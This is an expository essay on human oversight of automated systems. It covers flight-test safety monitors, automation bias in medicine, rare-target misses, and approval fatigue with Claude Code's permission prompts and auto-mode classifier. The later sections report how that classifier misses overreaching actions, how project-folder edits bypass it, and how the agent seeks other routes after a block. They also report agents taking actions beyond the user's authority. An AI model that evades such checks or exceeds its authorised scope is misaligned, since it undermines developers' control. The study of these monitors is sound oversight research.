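Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly know, so they need a clear signal to abort. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, propose a monitor that gives this signal. In their example, the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They count a flight as unsafe once the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and want a warning 0.25 seconds before that.

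The monitor works as follows:

1. Engineers simulate the manoeuvre repeatedly, varying the aircraft's unknown properties, until they have 50 unsafe flights and a larger number of safe ones.
2. For each unsafe flight they go back to 0.25 seconds before the violation and take the last three readings. A simple linear model uses these to predict the aircraft's state at the end of the 0.25 seconds. They make similar predictions for moments in the safe flights.
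3. They score each prediction by its squared distance from the nearest unsafe prediction minus its squared distance from the nearest safe one. A low score means that the flight resembles those that went wrong.
4. They sort the scores of the unsafe flights and choose a cut-off.
5. During a real flight, the monitor keeps predicting and scoring, and warns the pilot when the score is at or below the cut-off.

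The fourth step uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. With *N* unsafe flights and an acceptable miss rate of *ε*, the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.

Suppose nine unsafe flights have scores of −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2, 1 and 3, and the engineers will accept a miss rate of 20 percent. Then *k* is 10 × 0.8, or 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1, so the monitor warns at any score of 1 or less.

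This works because, before its score is known, a tenth unsafe flight from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 10.

For the 50 flights in the study and a limit of 5 percent, *k* is 51 × 0.95 rounded up, or 49. The cut-off is the second-highest score, and the chance of a miss is about 2 in 51, or 3.9 percent. A 5 percent limit needs at least 19 flights. With only nine, *k* would be 10, which is more than the number of scores.

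### What the guarantee means and what breaks it

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5 percent of flights that become unsafe will do so without a timely warning. It does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that warned on every flight would satisfy it. A monitor that catches 95 percent of unsafe flights could still give mostly false warnings, like the invented scanner.

The monitor also shows the pilot the conformal p-value, a number between 0 and 1, and warns when it exceeds the chosen miss rate. The p-value is roughly the share of unsafe flights that looked at least as safe as the present one. In the small example, a current score of −3 gives a p-value of (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4, because three of the nine scores are higher and the calculation also counts the present flight. A pilot could easily misread this as a 40 percent chance of a violation. Knowing a little about the method would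 prevent this mistake, although a better label on the display might prevent it more easily.

The proof assumes that the real flight is "exchangeable" with the simulated unsafe ones, meaning it could have been any one of them, drawn at random. This assumption fails if the simulator gets the physics wrong, if the aircraft's true properties lie outside the simulated range, or if the pilot moves the rudder differently than in the simulations. The guarantee also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. If the threshold is 0.5 g but the tail can break at 0.4 g, timely warnings are of little use.

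A less obvious limitation is that the guarantee is an average over possible aircraft. Feldman and colleagues treat the flight path as fully determined by the aircraft's properties, so if the monitor fails to warn of an unsafe manoeuvre in a particular aircraft, it will fail every time the manoeuvre is repeated in that aircraft. A pilot who expects the monitor to miss one in 20 unsafe flights may be flying an aircraft in which it misses all of them.

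A timely warning also does not guarantee a rescue. A quarter of a second is very little time to react, even for a test pilot who is expecting trouble. Feldman and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation, without pilots. They calibrated it on ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 flights. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and colleagues' monitor produced fewer false alarms than most of the alternatives they tried, but a simpler one did better. The simpler one predicted the sideways acceleration and compared that with the known limit, a rule that a pilot can learn in one sentence. In this test, the method that was easier to understand was also more accurate. Feldman and colleagues reply that nobody can write such a rule when safety depends on, say, a long structural calculation. Their method is more general, but the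 experiment included no case that required that generality.

No pilot can evaluate a warning in 0.25 seconds, so the sensible response is to abort at once. Human judgement is needed before take-off, when the test team decides whether to rely on the monitor. At that point the pilot should know the monitor's limits, for example that it covers only this manoeuvre within a certain range of aircraft properties. An engineer on the team should know enough about the method to judge whether that range is wide enough.

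### A planner for the next manoeuvre

A test flight also involves slower decisions, such as what to fly next. Traditionally, engineers decide this before the flight and write it on a fixed list, the test card. Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues built a planner that chooses during the flight (*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026). It maintains a statistical model of how the aircraft pitches and tracks how uncertain that model is at each flight condition. It considers 136 manoeuvres that differ in speed, g-forces and how quickly the pilot pulls up and pushes over. It simulates pairs of successive manoeuvres and looks for the next one to fly that will reduce the uncertainty most, with small penalties for fuel and changes of speed. The pilot sees the choice as a card with target values and a curve to follow.

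A flight instructor flew 24 simulated F-16 sorties: eight with the planner, eight with a "greedy" version that planned only one manoeuvre ahead, and eight with a fixed test card. Each sortie began with the same three manoeuvres, followed by seven more.

| Method | Total reduction in uncertainty | Fuel used (lb) | Reduction per 1,000 lb of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner looking two manoeuvres ahead | 0.342 | 753 | 0.454 |
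| Greedy planner | 0.317 | 929 | 0.341 |
| Fixed test card | 0.358 | 1,667 | 0.215 |

The test card reduced the uncertainty most in total, but its lead over the planner was well within the variation between sorties, and it used more than twice as much fuel. Bostock and colleagues consider efficiency more relevant than total reduction because real sorties end when fuel or time runs out.

A pilot confirming one of these cards has time to think, unlike one responding to the monitor's warning, and can use subject knowledge to check that the manoeuvre is safe at this altitude and in this weather. But a safe card may still be a poor choice, and the pilot can't tell by looking at it whether the engineers would have learned more from one of the other 135. The published procedure goes straight from showing the card to flying it. If the test team wants a confirmation step there, it should ask the pilot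 about safety and have someone who can examine the model judge the value of the information.

That person has to examine how the planner measures success, because it uses its own uncertainty, which can shrink even while the model is wrong. They also have to examine how it weighs fuel against information. In its scoring formula, a manoeuvre that burned all the remaining fuel would lose points equal to only 2 percent of what a typical manoeuvre earns for the information it gathers. That may be reasonable for a simulator, but someone should decide whether it is right for a real aircraft, and they need to understand this part of the method to do so.

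People may know that a machine is capable and still be unwilling to rely on it. In Wang, Hou and colleagues' *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), test pilots accepted larger and faster test motions when they were flying than when the autonomous system was, even though they knew the system had finer control. The evidence is limited because it comes from two pilots and three engineers who rated their own trust afterwards from recordings.

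### Does showing the method help people catch errors?

One way to help operators is to use a simple model and show them how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction.

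People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow good predictions more closely, and people who saw a formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. One test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-fact model priced at $1,516,000. A person with common sense could see that something was wrong. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself.

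The simpler model was almost as accurate as the other. On the 12 test apartments with known prices, both were wrong by about 21 percent on average. The trade-off between simplicity and performance therefore depends on the task, and a shop should measure it before buying a scanner whose method nobody can understand. The experiment also separates method knowledge, which is the ability to predict a machine's output, from failure knowledge, which is the ability to predict its errors. People can get better at predicting the output while getting worse at predicting the errors.

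With complex models, designers usually explain the individual verdict instead of the whole method. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested image explanations that highlighted what had influenced the AI. According to OR Manager (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure, and half of them received explanations.

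Seeing a standard AI model's predictions and explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. When the researchers deliberately biased the AI, its predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the AI's bias by showing that it relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that bone density does not cause respiratory failure. But they also had to realise that a highlighted bone was a sign of a faulty model, and then diagnose the patient without its help.

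Other studies found little evidence that explanations improve accuracy. In one experiment in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a highlighted image. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of the gains because the three conditions came in that order. In another experiment in the review, 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to change the AI's prediction. These explanations improved participants' understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not clinicians, and their satisfaction does not show that they would catch more errors.

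A positive result can also mislead if all the advice tested was correct, as it was in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Anything that made clinicians agree with the advice more often would have raised accuracy in that study, including an explanation that made them less critical. An experiment can show whether explanations help operators catch errors only if some of the advice is wrong.

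### Explanations that make checking cheap

Operators are more likely to check a verdict if checking it is easy. The medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A reasonable interpretation is that explanations help when they make a verdict easier to check, but do little or even cause harm when they only make it sound more convincing.

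For example, the invented scanner could explain an alarm by reporting that the echo resembles those of 40 known cracks, but the inspector cannot do much with this. If the scanner instead reports that the crack is 3 millimetres from the second bolt hole, the inspector can pick up a lamp and look. The second explanation is far more useful, though it reveals less about the method.

On this account, the highlighted X-rays failed because they didn't make the diagnosis easier to check. The clinicians could see where the AI had looked, but still had to work out what was wrong with the patient. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a correlation and on a comparison between quite different tasks. The shop could test it by giving some inspectors the location and others the list of similar cracks, with the same share of false alarms in each group.

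A verdict of "sound" is harder to explain in this way, because there is no spot to look at. The inspector would have to examine the whole part to confirm that it has no crack. At best, the scanner could list the places where its view was poor, so the inspector could check where it was most likely to have missed a crack.

### Does training help?

If explanations on the screen are not enough, an organisation could teach operators about the machine before they use it. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

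Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 percent consulted them, NEJM Clinician reports. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points.

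Even after 20 hours of training, physicians did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. But it is less clear that the wrong advice harmed them. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 84.9 percent score includes any help the physicians got from correct answers. If unaided physicians would have scored 70 percent on these cases, even the flawed recommendations would have helped slightly. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from automation bias.

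The trial also had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The twenty-hour course covered language models in general, but operators need to know which cases their particular machine gets wrong. Ten minutes on the kinds of patient that the model they are using tends to misdiagnose may be more useful than the whole course.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, which again gave wrong advice on three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three AI models from different families produced the case ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher.

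This suggests that operators can use knowledge of a method's failures when they see it alongside the case. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. When several models miss the same error, the traffic light will be green for a wrong answer.

### Checking the result without following the method

The strongest objection to teaching operators the method is that people can often check a result well without knowing how it was produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. This works whether the answer came from an algorithm, a lucky guess or a machine that is usually wrong.

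Hager's measurement of the Therac-25 was a check of this kind. He deliberately produced the malfunction, measured the radiation and found that the machine was delivering far too much. He needed a measuring instrument to do this, but no knowledge of the software.

His experience also shows that an independent check can fail too, and that whoever uses it needs to know how. After the first accident he checked the machine's calibration and found it within specification, because the fault did not occur in an ordinary test. After the second, his first measurement of the faulty beam read about 804 rads. He realised that the beam had overwhelmed the instrument, adjusted it, and measured a dose above 4,000 rads. AECL later measured 25,000.

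An operator can check results instead of understanding the method when the check is much easier than the original task, covers everything that matters, doesn't share the machine's errors, and comes before the harm. Checking a multiplication meets these conditions. In the invented shop, looking at a marked crack under a lamp nearly meets them if the crack reaches the surface. Glancing at a "sound" part does not, because the inspector cannot see inside it. Nobody can check a forecast this way until the event has happened, so the test pilot has to rely on a statistical guarantee.

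The check must also apply to the case in question. If the shop cuts open 100 parts that the scanner passed and finds no cracks, the result is evidence about similar parts, but not about a part with a new coating. The more a case differs from those the shop has tested, the more the shop needs someone who understands the method well enough to judge whether the old results still apply.

A barrier can sometimes replace both understanding and checking by the operator. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but separate protective circuits kept its beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever new students edited the settings in unusual ways. The circuits kept patients safe for years before anyone knew why the fuses were blowing.

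### Testing whether someone understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. Bloomfield points to the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which someone believes they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. A signed statement such as "I understand the limitations of this system" is therefore weak evidence that the operator understands them.

Bloomfield proposes testing reviewers instead. They might have to turn a formal safety argument into a coherent story, defend it without automated tools, or respond to a machine-generated argument that is plausible but logically flawed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system.

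Under the method, the decision-maker states in writing that they understand enough to make a particular decision, and supports that claim by showing they can reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if circumstances changed, challenge it, and revise it. They must do this for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision that way.

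The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on each item. Someone who knows a test's result but not how the test works can record that gap and move on if only the result matters. If the gap does matter, they must fill it, find good reasons to trust someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Barrett and colleagues call justified reliance on another person "warranted deference".

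The Therac-25 case shows why the justification matters. In early 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have caused a patient's strange burns. AECL replied that it could not, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. An earlier letter had claimed that new safety devices improved the hazard rate by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The hospital's physicist believed the company. Leveson and Turner note that the staff had no means of investigating further, so they could hardly have understood the machine. But a list of what their decision depended on would have included the claim that no other patient had been injured, and AECL was the only source for it.

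Barrett and colleagues tried their method over 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI system to write its code. Team members played the parts of expert and decision-maker. Preparing the statements forced them to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves. The exercise also led them to change the decision from deploying the AI to investing in better controls first. However, the team designed the tests but did not take them, and it is still unknown whether people who pass such tests make better decisions.

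Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be an especially important ability to test. The apartment experiment suggests a refinement, because participants who could predict the model's output were no better at noticing its mistakes. The invented shop should therefore ask its inspectors to predict when the scanner will be wrong. It could show each inspector 20 parts, ten of which the scanner had misjudged, and ask about each part separately so that the inspector doesn't learn the number of errors. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

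The shop could add a test with a planted flaw, such as an explanation that points to a bolt hole the part doesn't have. An inspector who accepts the explanation has probably not compared it with the part. A test this long would be too much to require of every machine operator, but it is a modest requirement for someone whose decision puts a part into an aircraft.

### More interaction, less clarity about responsibility?

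A machine could ask the operator questions while it is working, instead of explaining its verdict afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues argue that these questions give the operator clues about the machine's method, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones.

Chiodo and colleagues also find that long exchanges between human and machine make responsibility harder to assign. If a person only accepts or rejects the final result, their contribution is easy to identify. In a long exchange, the human's answers affect the machine's next question, which affects the human's next answer, and after a failure it may be impossible to tell which contribution mattered most. They conclude that the trade-off between explanation and clear responsibility is "unavoidable".

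The argument is theoretical, and neither half of it always holds. A question shows what information the machine collects but not how it uses that information. If the scanner prompts the inspector for a part's age and then doesn't use it, the inspector gets a false idea of the method. A single verdict with a well-chosen explanation could be more informative than 20 such questions.

Good records can also make it easier to find which answers affected a verdict. Suppose an inspector answers ten yes-or-no questions before the machine gives a wrong verdict. If the software behaves the same way each time, an engineer can rerun it ten times, changing one answer each time, to see which changes alter the verdict. Chiodo and colleagues object that the effect of an answer may remain unknown even if someone recorded it. This is true in some cases. Changing the second answer may lead the machine to ask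 a different third question, which nobody answered. Two mistakes may also each have been enough to cause the failure, so that correcting only one makes no difference.

Tracing the cause of a failure can therefore be impossible, especially after a long exchange. But causing a failure is different from being responsible for it. An organisation can assign duties in advance, for instance by making the inspector responsible for answering honestly and carefully, and the company responsible for which questions the machine asks and how it uses the answers. After a failure, investigators can ask who neglected a duty, even if they cannot say how much each answer contributed.

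Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the disease, so the House of Lords made employers liable in proportion to the exposure. Chiodo and colleagues offer this ruling as a model for failures that involve both people and machines. But the ruling also weakens their claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, since it shows that the law can allocate liability without settling the cause.

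A simple confirmation, however, can make responsibility look clearer than it is. In Tyler, there was never any doubt that the operator had pressed P. But through no fault of her own, she was working with a code that nobody had explained, a display that showed an underdose and no way to see or hear her patient.

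## Choosing which decisions go to a person

The Therac-25 operator pressed "proceed" because nearly every pause she had seen was harmless. Asking a person to confirm every decision teaches the same habit, even though it looks cautious. Few of the cases the person sees are dangerous, and people tend to miss what they rarely find. There are also so many requests that people stop reading them. An organisation can reduce both problems by sending people fewer cases, if it can tell which ones they need to see.

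### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images in a simulated baggage check. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

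Rarity affects professionals too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

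Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, a very large effect), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which hints at publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller. The invented inspector in design B had the same problem with rare targets.

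Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when searchers learned after every case whether they had been right. This complicates keeping operators informed, because when danger is rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An inspector who hears the outcome for every held part will hear "sound" 97 times for each crack. The experiments gave feedback on all cases, not only held ones, so the shop can't be sure of the same result. It should still watch for inspectors who hold fewer parts over the months.

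How often each kind of danger occurs may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from the game Airport Scanner, in which players looked for 78 banned items. Players spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time in only 27 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, an inspector who regularly finds cracks at bolt holes could easily overlook a kind of crack that turns up once in five years.

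The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, inserted between periods of normal work, improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases in breast screening did no better than having a second reader.

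A more direct approach is to change which parts the inspector sees. The invented shop's better scanner passes 9,707 parts a year, five of them cracked. If its scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the 300 passed parts that scored closest to the alarm threshold will include three of the five cracked ones. An inspector who sees only those 300 is looking for one cracked part in 100 instead of one in 1,941.

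### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as one person answers many confirmation requests. Some of the best data on it come from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs code on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Developers accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

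A high approval rate for commands proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read them. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. A plan describes the whole job before work begins, whereas a permission prompt shows one command out of dozens or hundreds, and refusing it delays work that the developer wants finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies it as a difficulty in its own right that the person who must scrutinise the agent is also trying to get something done with it.

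People who tire of being asked about everything also find ways to switch the questions off. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Anthropic then directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent.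 Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers' refusals overlapped heavily with auto mode's. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those, about 5 percent. If the same people in the same state had reviewed everything that auto mode approved, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do much better, but the experiment did not test that.

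The 13.6 percent figure may not hold for developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was wiped. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the sessions with more than 50 earlier prompts may have differed in other ways, such as having testers who click faster. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the testers and the automated check refused, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. Even so, developers who did three times as well as these testers would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

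Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had an AI model grade how much harm each one contained. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it were no safer. The grader's errors could also favour one mode.

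### What the automated check misses

Claude Code's auto mode is one way of choosing which decisions go to a person. It approves harmless actions such as reading a file, along with edits inside the project folder, and sends most other actions to an AI classifier. The classifier's fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews the flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

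Independent researchers found far more misses than Anthropic did. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but how far the agent could go was not. The automated check missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70 percent of those that went too far and blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones.

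In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test a later version of Claude Code and two rival products. The researchers judged each action against a fixed list of what the user had authority to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside that authority and blocked 19 of 52 inside it. The samples are small, and when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the checker approved 10 one time and 16 another.

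| Test of Claude Code's automated check | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real work by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026 (classifier only) | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
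| Same recorded actions, with the user's limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

The results conflict less than they appear to. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous whatever the user wanted, whereas a command in the ambiguous tasks might be wrong only because the file it deleted belonged to a colleague. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the agent would have had to guess the rules however well it reasoned. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could change, in which environment and for which component, all three checkers missed far fewer of the same unauthorised actions and blocked fewer of the acceptable ones. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with that sentence included, they proposed no unauthorised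 actions in 384 attempts.

The developer has information that the machine lacks about what belongs to whom. It is easiest to supply at the start, in one sentence or while reviewing a plan, rather than at the fifty-first approval prompt. Real developers won't write such sentences as well as Yang and colleagues did, because the researchers took theirs from the answer key. No one has tested people on these ambiguous commands, and a developer who knows which files belong to a colleague could still approve their deletion out of habit.

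Using a stronger model as the checker was no substitute. It did not reduce misses for the two rival products. It cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In its earlier post, the company conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, but few people seem to stay that careful for long. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

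### A rule for referral

Whether to refer a decision to a person depends on how likely the machine is to be wrong, how bad the error would be, and how much the person's review would help. If the machine's verdict has a probability *p* of being wrong, and correcting a wrong verdict would avoid a loss of *L*, then acting on the verdict without review has an expected loss of *p* × *L*.

A review costs *k*. The operator catches a share *c* of wrong verdicts, which leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. But the operator also reverses a share *f* of correct verdicts, each at a loss of *M*. As a correct verdict has a probability of 1 − *p*, this adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*. Review is worthwhile when its total cost is less than that of acting without it, which simplifies to:

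*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

Suppose that in the invented shop a cracked part that flies costs $1,000,000 on average, counting the majority of cracks that will not cause a crash. A review costs $20. The inspector catches half of the scanner's errors and wrongly holds 1 percent of sound parts, and each wrong hold costs $2,000 for a second examination and the delay. Including wrong holds, a review then costs about $40 on average, so the inspector should review any part with more than a 0.008 percent chance of a hidden crack, or one in 12,500. If the inspector catches only 5 percent of errors, the threshold is ten times higher, at 0.08 percent.

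The parts that the better scanner passes have, on average, a 0.05 percent chance of a crack, which lies between those two thresholds. At these prices, having an inspector look at all of them pays for itself only if the inspector catches more than about 8 percent of the missed cracks. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers started well above that figure and ended below it. Inspecting metal is a different job from approving commands, but if inspectors tired in the same way, the review would cost more than it saved by the end of a session.

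The rule treats *c* as fixed, but it falls as the number of reviews rises, because each added part takes some attention away from the others. Suppose the inspector would catch half of the missed cracks among the 300 most doubtful parts, but only a fifth if reviewing all 9,707. The inspector would then catch 1.5 cracks a year with the short pile and one with the full pile, which takes 32 times as many reviews. The shop should therefore add another cost to the right-hand side, equal to the drop in catch rate caused by one more case, times the number of errors already in the pile, times *L*. In this example, that cost is about $96 for each extra part, more than the costs of the review and the wrongful holds combined.

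The rule also leaves out a third option, which is to skip the inspector and use a better check. If the second examination finds every crack, sending all 300 doubtful parts straight there would cost $600,000 and find three cracks. The inspector would find half as many for about $12,000. If each crack found saves $1,000,000, the second examination is the better choice despite its higher cost. With these figures and an inspector who catches half of the cracks, a part should go directly to the second examination if its chance of a hidden crack is above about 0.4 percent.

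The same reasoning supports Anthropic's advice about production systems. When *L* is very large, even a small chance of error justifies a review. But the advice works only if reviews are rare enough for people to do them properly. If a developer labels every change high-stakes, *c* will drop and the reviews will be worth little.

Reviewing fewer parts also gives inspectors less practice. Mitchell and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern about fading skills, and an inspector who sees 300 parts a year instead of 9,707 could forget what an ordinary sound part looks like. The shop would have to provide that practice in some other way and count its cost.

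### Releasing laboratory results by rule

Hospital laboratories have used selective referral for decades. A large laboratory produces thousands of blood results a day, and a technologist who had to approve each one would mostly see normal numbers. Many laboratories therefore use autoverification, in which software releases a result to the physician if it passes a fixed set of checks and otherwise holds it for a technologist. The proportion released without review varies with the laboratory and the type of test, but it is often well over half, and in some laboratories about nine in ten.

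The tests check that the result lies within set limits, that the analyser reported no fault and that recent quality-control samples gave correct results. The software may also compare the result with the patient's previous one (a "delta check") and look for signs of a poor sample. For example, if a patient's potassium jumps from normal yesterday to dangerous today, the patient may be seriously ill, or red blood cells may have burst in the tube and leaked potassium. The technologist can check the sample for signs of burst cells, call the ward and ask for a new sample.

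This division of labour works well because the technologist gets results in which problems are fairly common, has time for each case, and can obtain independent evidence. It also helps that the rules do not depend on a machine's estimate of its own accuracy, and that a person can read them and test them on old results before switching them on. But if someone puts the wrong patient's label on a tube and both patients are healthy, every number will be normal and the software will release the result.

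### AI-supported mammography: the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested selective referral by randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score and, on the more suspicious images, marks showing where the AI had found something.

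| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

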